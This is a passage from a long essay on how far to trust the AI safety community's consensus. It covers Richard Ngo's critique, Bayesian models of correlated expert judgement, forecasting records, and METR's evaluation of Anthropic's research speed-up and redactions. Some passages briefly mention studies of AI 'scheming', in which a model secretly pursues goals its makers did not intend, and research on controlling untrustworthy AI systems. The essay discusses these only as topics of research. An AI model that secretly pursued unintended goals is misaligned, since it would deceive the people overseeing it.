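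This is a plausible story with little direct evidence behind it, and Yudkowsky told readers they could call it a just-so story. He also described noticing the temptation in himself. After a reporter wrote a hostile article about him, he began writing about the experience and realised that nobody would stop him from telling only his side. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure, and he sat still until it passed. He concluded that people corrupted by power are not a different sort of person from everyone else.

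In the second essay, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he compared the human mind to corrupted hardware. If people's brains make seizing power look altruistic whether or not it is, then the fact that it looks altruistic is poor evidence that it would help anyone. This can be written as

chance that taking power would help = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the chance before thinking it over, *h* is how often a helpful seizure of power looks helpful to the person considering it, and *f* is how often a harmful one does. Suppose that *p* is 20% and *h* is 90%. For a clear-headed person with an *f* of 15%, finding the case convincing raises the chance to 60%. For someone whose *f* is 80%, it raises the chance only to 22%.

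Yudkowsky therefore proposed the rule "For the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power", which he thought people should follow even when breaking it seems likely to do more good. He still judged actions by their consequences, but he thought people would do more harm by making exceptions whenever their own reasoning recommended it than by keeping to the rule.

The rule forbids cheating, and he says he also would not commit murder or rob banks to fund good causes. Bankman-Fried's fraud clearly violates the rule, but applying for a job at Anthropic does not. Extending the rule to honest ways of gaining influence would require evidence that people's judgement is about as bad in those cases. The experiments on power and personal stakes did find bias, but it was mostly smaller than *f* = 80% would suggest.

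Higher-order evidence is philosophers' term for evidence about the reliability of one's own thinking. In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), David Christensen describes a medical resident who prescribes a treatment and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He has learned nothing new about the patient, but he should be less sure of the prescription and check it again. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), however, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio questions whether such evidence can overturn a conclusion that someone reached by sound reasoning.

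The disagreement matters less when the resident is about to act, because he can't tell from his own reasoning whether this is one of the times he got it right. If checking takes little effort and a mistake could kill the patient, he should check. An alignment researcher who learns that respected colleagues talked themselves into harmful projects is in a similar position if he reasons as they did. Leo Gao, who rejected their arguments at the time, has less reason to doubt himself.

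Ngo's argument works best with this meaning of standing. It needs no claim about rights, and premise 5 becomes advice that a researcher could accept for her own reasons. But the conclusion is weaker. If she doubts her own reasoning, she should move back towards what she would have believed without it, as with the drop from 60% to 22%. Her doubts don't show that the opposite plan is better. If she distrusts her reasons for joining a company, she should be just as careful about reasons for leaving that would make her popular.

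### A network with no membership list

One commenter on Ngo's essay wrote that there is no actual community, only "a messy network of ideas and relationships and money". Nobody can expel a member, and if four-fifths of the network agreed on some restriction, Anthropic's donors could still fund the rest. Newcomers looking for jobs would then go where the funding was.

A network like this can't make a promise or give up a right. Ngo partly agrees, saying in the same discussion that the community has lost the ability to steer and is no longer a very relevant actor. But if the community can't act as one body, premise 6 is doubtful, because it is hard to see how the whole network could have failed to hold its leaders to account. Particular people failed, including funders who kept giving and colleagues who knew the arguments were bad and said nothing.

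However, members of a network can share its reputation. Sam Marks of Anthropic raised this while trying to restate Ngo's view. He suggested that even if his own research is good, doing it under the name of AI safety may lend credibility to recruiters who use that name to fill jobs he considers harmful. Ngo said this was part of his concern but not the main part. Marks prefers to avoid public disputes about groups and has instead said which jobs he thinks are worth taking.

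So the reply refutes the claim that the community has forfeited a right, but outsiders can still stop treating "works on AI safety" as a reason to trust someone. A legislator's aide who hears from an AI safety researcher could ask what that person has worked on, who pays them and when they last publicly disagreed with their employer.

Another commenter wanted to solve the problem by creating a body that could be responsible. He imagined merging METR, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and several other groups under one boss, who would decide matters such as how hard to push the companies. Outsiders would then know whom to blame, but the boss would also control most of the field's jobs, giving colleagues even more reason to withhold criticism.

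### If scrupulous people stay out

A reader of Yudkowsky's first essay asked why, if power corrupts everyone, somebody who knows this shouldn't take it, since they are probably no worse than the next person and perhaps a little better. Another reader replied that refusing power sometimes means nobody gets it, as when George Washington, in Yudkowsky's account, refused a crown and America had no king. The same reader added that a person may do more good without power than they would after it had corrupted them.

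AI development is a harder case than the American one, because several companies will keep building AI no matter who resigns. Suppose a researcher is offered a seat on a committee that decides whether a company's models are safe to release. She thinks she would make the right decision 70% of the time, and that the person who would otherwise get the seat would do so 50% of the time. If a few years of salary and friendships at the company would lower her own rate to 55%, her advantage would shrink from 20 percentage points to 5. That may still be worth having, but it could easily be smaller than the error in her estimate of her own judgement.

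People also tend to apply this reasoning unevenly. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count the good effects of one's work but excuse the bad ones by arguing that somebody else would have caused them.

Ngo proposes that people choose as if they were deciding for many others like them. He expects this to make them less willing to join unethical organisations in the hope of limiting the damage. Another participant noticed that the same principle can support the opposite choice, because people applying it must also imagine every researcher who fears AI leaving at the same time. The principle gives a clear answer only when combined with a view about what would happen next, which the two sides disagree about.

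Humanitarian organisations faced a similar choice in 1994. After the genocide in Rwanda, some of those responsible took control of refugee camps in Zaire and diverted part of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other groups stayed because the refugees still needed food and medicine. Rubenstein describes aid groups that contribute to wrongs committed mainly by others as having "spattered hands". One group could leave more easily because others stayed, but those who stayed could not claim that their aid did no harm.

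The reply that worse people would step in shows that a general duty to abstain would be a mistake. But the existence of worse people doesn't make anyone trustworthy, and every faction in a race can make the same argument about the others. The argument supports taking a particular post when someone can say what a replacement would do differently, preferably under rules that let other people remove them.

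If a community loses its standing, its critics don't necessarily gain the right to lead. Ngo admires the people campaigning to pause AI and thinks their movement is healthier than most of the field. But he worries that politicians could turn a law to pause AI into one that lets only a single party, or a president's favourite company, keep developing it.

### Good results and interested critics

Some of Ngo's critics think the results justify the choices. One told him that to discredit a whole approach by pointing to its harms, he had to say how large they were. Ngo answered that he objected mainly to the quality of the reasoning.

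Good results can't fully repair bad reasoning. Somebody who drives home drunk without an accident hasn't shown that he can be trusted with a bus. A thousand safe trips would be some evidence that he wasn't really drunk, but the AI safety community has only one history to judge by. Results count for more in judging legitimacy, since Buchanan and Keohane include comparative benefit among their tests, but honesty and accountability count too. The reply is most effective against premise 4. If the field's choices did more good than harm, its members did not produce the opposite of what they wanted, even if they broke a promise about how they would pursue it.

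Ngo has interests beyond the approval his criticism has won him. He says he is writing the series partly to persuade talented people to do the more theoretical research he favours. He also supervises trainees at MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers. In 2024 he listed recruiting people to one's own approach as an example of structural power-seeking, so the description now applies to him.

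By Cohen's reasoning, this may weaken Ngo's standing to blame others, but it doesn't affect premises 1 to 3. Anybody can check the stated purposes of the papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and readers who did check made him withdraw a claim about Amodei. His interests are a better reason to doubt the claims that nobody can check, such as his guesses about people's motives. Unlike most critics, he has also asked readers to tell him if he holds other people to a higher standard than himself.

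### Getting standing back

Ngo does not treat the loss as permanent. He says alignment researchers think more earnestly about their effect on the world than any community of similar size, and he hopes some of them will learn from what went wrong. He already feels solidarity with anyone in the field who is open to alternatives.

What a community would have to do to regain its standing depends on what kind it has lost. An honest admission helps a lot with standing to blame, because Wallace objects to people who exempt themselves. Bengio made such an admission in his open letter, describing his own motivated reasoning before urging others to leave the companies. An apology does much less for legitimacy. The population control movement recovered some trust by giving up coercion and giving women more say. Similarly, an AI company or a large funder would have to let outsiders inspect its decisions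 and overrule some of them.

Self-trust takes longest, because a person needs a record of being right, or of noticing when they were wrong. Ngo suggests that people publicly state which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when those beliefs turn out to be false or their reasons change. He prefers individuals to do this in their own names, because a group statement makes it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly said he intended Anthropic not to push capabilities forward, employees would have known how to respond when the company began pushing them forward. A researcher joining a company now could write down what would make her leave and give the list to a friend who works elsewhere.

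## When to defer less to a community's consensus

A researcher who has reason to doubt her own judgement will usually ask people she respects what they think. If those people have read the same essays and have the same mentors and funder, agreement among even a large majority of them may be little stronger as evidence than a few independent opinions.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that *n* people each estimate the chance that a safety technique will work, and that all of them are about equally accurate. If their errors are unrelated, most of the errors cancel out in the average. If they share assumptions, their errors are correlated, and no amount of averaging removes the shared part. With a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, their average is only as accurate as the average of

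*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

people whose errors are unrelated. For 100 people and an *r* of 0.2, that is 100/20.8, or about 5.

| People asked | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between people's errors, *r*, is 0.2, the first ten people count as 3.6 independent opinions and the next 990 add only 1.4. A field can therefore grow a hundredfold without its average opinion becoming much more reliable. Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety, and it must vary with the question. Researchers probably share fewer errors about whether an experiment was sound than about whether taking a job at an AI company does good.

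Many questions have a yes or no answer, such as whether a plan will reduce risk. Bayes' rule then gives the value of a community's endorsement:

odds after = odds before × (chance of endorsement if the claim is true / chance of endorsement if it is false).

Suppose a newcomer gives a claim even odds, and the community endorses true claims of this kind 90% of the time and false ones 30% of the time. Its endorsement triples the odds and raises her estimate to 75%. But if members would endorse a false claim 80% of the time, because it suits them or because they would suffer for objecting, the endorsement raises her estimate only to about 53%. The community endorses true claims equally often in both cases, but it endorses false ones more often in the second, which is hard to see from outside.

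The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applies the same rule to a guru with devoted followers. Once the guru has endorsed a claim, the followers accept it whether it is true or false. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1, and even a thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's own word. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

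A colleague's agreement adds evidence if she checks the reasons. Suppose that when a respected researcher endorses a claim, she agrees 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. If the researcher's endorsement had already tripled the odds, the two together raise a 50% probability to 82%. By this reasoning, a small group can outweigh a much larger one if its members are more reliable or think more independently.

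### Signs that a consensus rests on knowledge

Nobody can look up these numbers for a real field, so philosophers have proposed signs that are easier to observe. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that we can trust a consensus when knowledge best explains why people agree. He thinks this is likely when they share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their words, different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and the group is socially diverse.

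Miller gives the 1994 Cairo conference on population as a possible example of a consensus that lacked shared meaning. According to one analysis he cites, the delegates could act as if they agreed because phrases such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" were open to interpretation. If so, the ambiguity may have been good diplomacy, but the delegates' agreement is weak evidence for any particular policy.

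Ngo makes a similar complaint about "alignment research". Some people work directly on the hard parts of the problem, others do work meant to help them, and others build larger models for the helpers to study. If all of this counts as alignment research, someone who builds larger models can justify her job by the importance of the problem without showing that her work helps solve it. A survey that found wide support for "more alignment research" would not show which of these activities the respondents had in mind.

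Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by studies of both patients and smoke chemistry. If tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all the studies, knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement, even though the evidence is varied. A trustworthy consensus would have to include researchers with other sources of funding.

People with different interests can still make the same mistake. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists doubted that bacteria could survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term treatment with antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make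 his case, and later shared a Nobel Prize. Something similar could happen in AI safety. An engineer who likes the salary at an AI company, a scientist who likes its models, and a policy adviser who likes having contacts there each have a different reason to conclude that working closely with the companies is wise.

Experts may also hide their disagreements. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on the dangers of atomic radiation, although they disagreed about what dose was safe. According to a historical study that Miller discusses, the geneticists feared that if they seemed divided, physicists would take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. AI safety researchers who lobby a government have the same temptation to seem united, so a private vote would be better evidence of what they think than a joint letter.

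The philosopher Helen Longino judges a community by how it handles criticism. She sets four norms: critics need publicly recognised venues, they need shared public standards to appeal to, the community has to respond to their criticism ("uptake"), and intellectual authority has to be spread equally among qualified people ("tempered equality") (Rolin 2021; *The Deep Sociality of Science*, Science for the People). If critics publish every month but nobody ever changes a plan as a result, the field tolerates criticism but fails the norm of uptake.

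When two experts disagree, Goldman says, a layperson can compare their arguments, count the other experts on each side, check credentials, look for biases, and examine track records. Laypeople usually can't judge technical arguments, but they can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves most unanswered. Goldman warns that a quick, polished speaker can seem better informed than he is. Counting experts and checking credentials both depend on the field's own opinion of its members, so they fail if the whole field shares a bias. Goldman notes that a research community competing for money and recognition might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence, and that outsiders would struggle to notice.

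A layperson's best evidence about whether to trust experts may be their track record. An ordinary person today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. After enough correct predictions, a layperson can trust astronomers about eclipses without understanding their methods.

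### Ngo's tests for people

Ngo proposes norms for judging individuals. He wants people to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on and, as he explains in *What just happened?*, to write honest accounts of how those decisions turned out. Geoffrey Irving's explanation of his move from DeepMind to a British government institute is a partial example. Irving wrote that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI. He still thought the benefits were larger in many cases, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". Readers can learn more from this than from a list of achievements because they can see which argument he had doubts about.

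Ngo also wants people to sometimes give up money, prestige or power. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. He puts more weight on criticising powerful people when few others do. His examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, the campaigners for a pause, and Anthropic's stand against the Trump administration.

His reason is that an employee's silence misleads nobody if everybody knows she never criticises her employer. It does harm when outsiders assume she would speak up if something were wrong, and trust the company because she hasn't. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because if she would stay silent at both a good company and a bad one, her silence is no evidence about which kind she works for.

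Ngo's most disputed norm is that the community should, by default, treat claims about what would have happened otherwise as rationalisation when they are very hard to evaluate. For example, a researcher might say that her work on a more capable model is good for the world because a less careful company would have built it anyway. Ngo would assume she is rationalising unless she has shown enough integrity that people could expect her to blow the whistle on her employer or tell her boss that his research is harmful. He compares such arguments to that of a fund manager who says the whole market is a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. Few people can do that, and those who try make the bubble bigger.

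One commenter agreed that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard and that rationalisation is common, but objected that a norm this strict would require "way too much conformism" and rule out many good plans. They preferred a community in which people honestly try to think about consequences, even if some fool themselves. Ngo answered that the field had become as rigid as the machine learning establishment of the 2010s, and that people who contribute to an unhealthy field should find an alternative or "go sit on a beach somewhere". The commenter thought the community's work did more good than harm, so things would be worse if everyone left.

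The objection is good, because refusing a job also rests on counterfactuals. Jan Kulveit's group did not publish its ideas for improving language models because it assumed they would speed up AI, and nobody can check that either. If people apply the norm evenly, they have to reject almost every plan in the field, including a campaign for a pause. If they make exceptions for people with a reputation for integrity, newcomers will depend on the good opinion of established members, which makes it riskier to disagree with them.

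Another commenter argued that people who worry about rationalisation should rely more on standard methods that others can check, such as ordinary economics. Those methods tend to favour reasoning about marginal effects, which is the style of argument Ngo most distrusts.

A weaker version of the norm would avoid most of these problems. If someone would make the same uncheckable argument whether or not her work did good, the argument is almost no evidence that it does. But making it doesn't show that she is rationalising, and she may have better arguments. For example, Sam Marks of Anthropic suggested that if he would be glad for every AI company to read his research, he is probably not doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. By that test, he said, it might be a bad sign that he has been publishing less lately, though some of the unpublished work is too mundane to be worth writing up.

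### How independent the AI safety community is

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. A student might learn from a forum which problems matter, get career advice from people who agree, and then enter a competition whose judges share the same assumptions. The community they studied was smaller and poorer than today's, and it had to find some way to recruit because nobody else wanted to join the field.

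More recently, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* described similar ties. It found that many researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends, colleagues and partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both Transformer and the field, so the outlet had little to gain from the criticism. According to the article, the community works this way because universities could not afford to train the largest models and academic journals were too slow. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, said it was much easier to choose people he already knew. But if every team hires this way, the field's *r* will rise.

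The community does well on Longino's test of venues for criticism, since LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, host long and detailed arguments. It also shows some uptake of criticism. Ngo, for example, withdrew a claim when readers corrected him. The community does less well on equality of authority. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

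Shared standards are weaker still. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Academic reviewing of AI papers is often poor, so they may not have missed much useful feedback. But the first reason would worry Goldman, because a person who talks only to colleagues can't find out what an independent critic would say.

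Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how an AI model produces its answers by examining its internal parts, is an example of how fashion can draw people to a subject. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Language technology researchers complained that newcomers were reinventing known methods, though these researchers also compete with the newcomers for students and attention. The subject may still be worth studying, but the number of people working on it would be better evidence of the supply of grants and mentors than of its promise.

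Another team of researchers, quoted in Transformer, worries about studies of "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers reporting it, and that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. They compare the field with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped apes could talk saw more meaning in the animals' signs than was there. They take the risk of scheming seriously but want stricter methods, such as experiments that could show a model's behaviour to be innocent.

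Some junior researchers seem to copy whatever senior people do. A commenter on Ngo's essay gave the example of Redwood Research, which began its work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems for reasons that depended on its own abilities and on the situation at the time. In the commenter's account, many newcomers took up the topic without understanding those reasons, and partly wasted their time. Small grants and short training programmes pushed them to start experiments within days, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading.

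The commenter suspected that newcomers were afraid to propose this to a mentor or grantmaker, though they would probably have got a friendly answer. If so, their fear was harmful even though nobody had threatened them. Another participant said that despite caring deeply about AI safety, they had needed a grant and an official title to do anything significant. This participant expected that people who complained once Anthropic's money arrived would look like losers who hadn't got the jobs.

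These are individual impressions, and other members have seen the opposite. One commenter said the community respected people from AI companies more than theorists who had stayed away from those companies. Oliver Habryka replied that in his circle, working at an AI company was a big blow to someone's reputation. The first commenter had searched YouTube for Ngo and for Scott Garrabrant, a respected theorist, and found many more talks by Ngo. But another researcher replied that he disliked giving talks and had turned down many invitations, so the number of talks may reflect who enjoys speaking.

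The community therefore contains at least two circles that reward opposite choices, which is healthier than having one. An anonymous survey could show how much disagreement people keep to themselves. If 30% of grantees privately thought a funder's main strategy was wrong, but only 3% had ever said so under their own names, the public consensus would be much weaker evidence than it seemed. The 3% might also be unrepresentative, because people with other ideas may have left or never applied, as in Alzheimer's research.

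### The community's forecasts

The best argument for deferring to the AI safety community is that it foresaw rapid progress in AI when many better-known experts did not. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics thought its concerns were "very fringe". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave a median answer of 2035. AI experts, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, said 2030. Two companies' systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, but the group with closer ties to the community was off by fewer years.

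In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Many readers thought its timeline was absurdly fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that research at Anthropic is speeding up several months ahead of that timeline. Mowshowitz is close to the community himself, and one scenario doesn't establish a track record, but this one was specific enough to be proved wrong, and so far it has done well on this point.

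Some members predicted human-level AI too early. Ngo recalls Jan Leike arguing in 2019 that it was about six years away. Ngo says that Leike and Dario Amodei were right that progress would be faster than almost anyone thought, but wrong about the date. Members also disagreed about how gradually AI would improve. Paul Christiano expected more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did, and Ngo thinks events have proved Christiano right. A fair assessment would score every dated forecast by each person, including forgotten ones.

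These forecasters' record is a good reason to listen when they say that AI will soon be able to do something new, but a much weaker reason to accept their plans. Ngo thinks people wrongly took Christiano's successful predictions as support for OpenAI's research and strategy. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there that might have corrected them.

Members of the community also helped to bring about the progress they had predicted. Someone who forecasts that a company will build a powerful model, then joins it and builds one, has shown skill as an engineer as well as a forecaster. We can't infer from this success how well they judge things they can't influence, such as whether governments will regulate in time.

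### Outside evaluators

Much of the evidence about AI risk is inside AI companies, where neither the community nor its critics can see it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

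METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's own index of test scores, gave 1.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

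The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below 2. Its writers thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

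Anthropic's public sentence was therefore accurate but uninformative. A reader could have taken it to mean 1.2, and no outsider could have known better without the private report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

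METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it concluded that the corresponding section of the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it. An evaluator that has twice published unwelcome findings is more believable when it agrees with the company, because it evidently doesn't approve every claim it reviews.

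However, readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and was free to share its highest-level conclusions.

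Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible aim for anyone who fears a race, but it also protects the company's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. Readers know that something is missing but can't adjust for it accurately, just as they can't adjust accurately for a disclosed financial interest.

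METR's independence also depends on the question. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of models. An evaluator that relies on companies for continued access has some reason to soften its criticism of them. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that METR has hired people from organisations close to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving.

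These ties matter little to the figure of 1.97, which anyone with the same data could recalculate, but they matter more to a judgement such as whether the risk was low. METR's staff may share assumptions about that with both the company and its critics in AI safety. A second team with the same access but a different background, perhaps statisticians or auditors with no history in the field, would help most there. If the two teams disagreed, readers would learn how much the judgement depended on the evaluators' assumptions. The second team could also check whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions without making that evidence public.

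### Deferring less

Ngo says he can no longer defend deferring to the field's consensus about which research will help. For someone who agrees, a weak consensus is a reason to stay near their starting estimate, as in the Alzheimer's dispute, but not a reason to adopt the opposite view.

A newcomer can also split the consensus into separate claims. She could reasonably defer a lot on a forecast such as "AI will soon do most programming", because anyone will be able to check it and the people making it have done well on such questions. She could reasonably defer very little on career advice such as "I can do the most good by joining the company that builds it", because it is very hard to check and the speaker may be paid to believe it.

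When a claim matters to someone, she can ask the people who believe it what convinced them. Suppose she asks ten colleagues why they think a research programme is promising. Seven mention the same essay, two mention a friend who had read it, and one ran an experiment. She has two sources of evidence, the essay and the experiment, and would learn more from an hour with the experimenter than from asking ten more colleagues.

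Marks gives similar advice about jobs. He warns that staff at AI companies may choose favourable evidence or exaggerate how much good an applicant's work would do, and he recommends talking to thoughtful people who don't work at one. This advice goes against his employer's interest in recruiting. He also says Anthropic's leaders have generally responded well to good arguments, but adds that if they have tricked him about this, they could probably trick the applicant too.

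Critics need the same scrutiny. An academic who calls AI safety insular may want the students and grants it attracts. A campaigner needs supporters to stay alarmed, and a writer who attacks a famous community gets more readers than one who finds it roughly sound. Critics can also copy one another, so if twenty posts that accuse the field of corruption all rely on Ngo's history, she should count them as roughly one source. She can give more weight to what critics admit against their own side and to claims she can check herself.

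She should put her own opinion through the same process. If she writes down an estimate before she asks anyone, she can see later how much other people changed it and whether they gave a reason. In the experiment on lawsuits, listing the weaknesses of one's own case worked better than reading about bias, so she could list the weaknesses of hers before she argues with anybody.

She and a colleague could then each record predictions about the same 20 questions over a year, such as whether an experiment will replicate or whether a company will publish a promised report on time. If he gets 16 right and she gets 11, she should listen to him on questions of that kind, even if he belongs to the community she has learned to distrust. If he gets 9, his seniority is a poor reason to follow him. Twenty questions are too few to separate people of similar skill, and the scores won't show whether his long-term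 plan is wise. She still has to judge that by examining his reasons, preferably with someone whose job doesn't depend on the answer.
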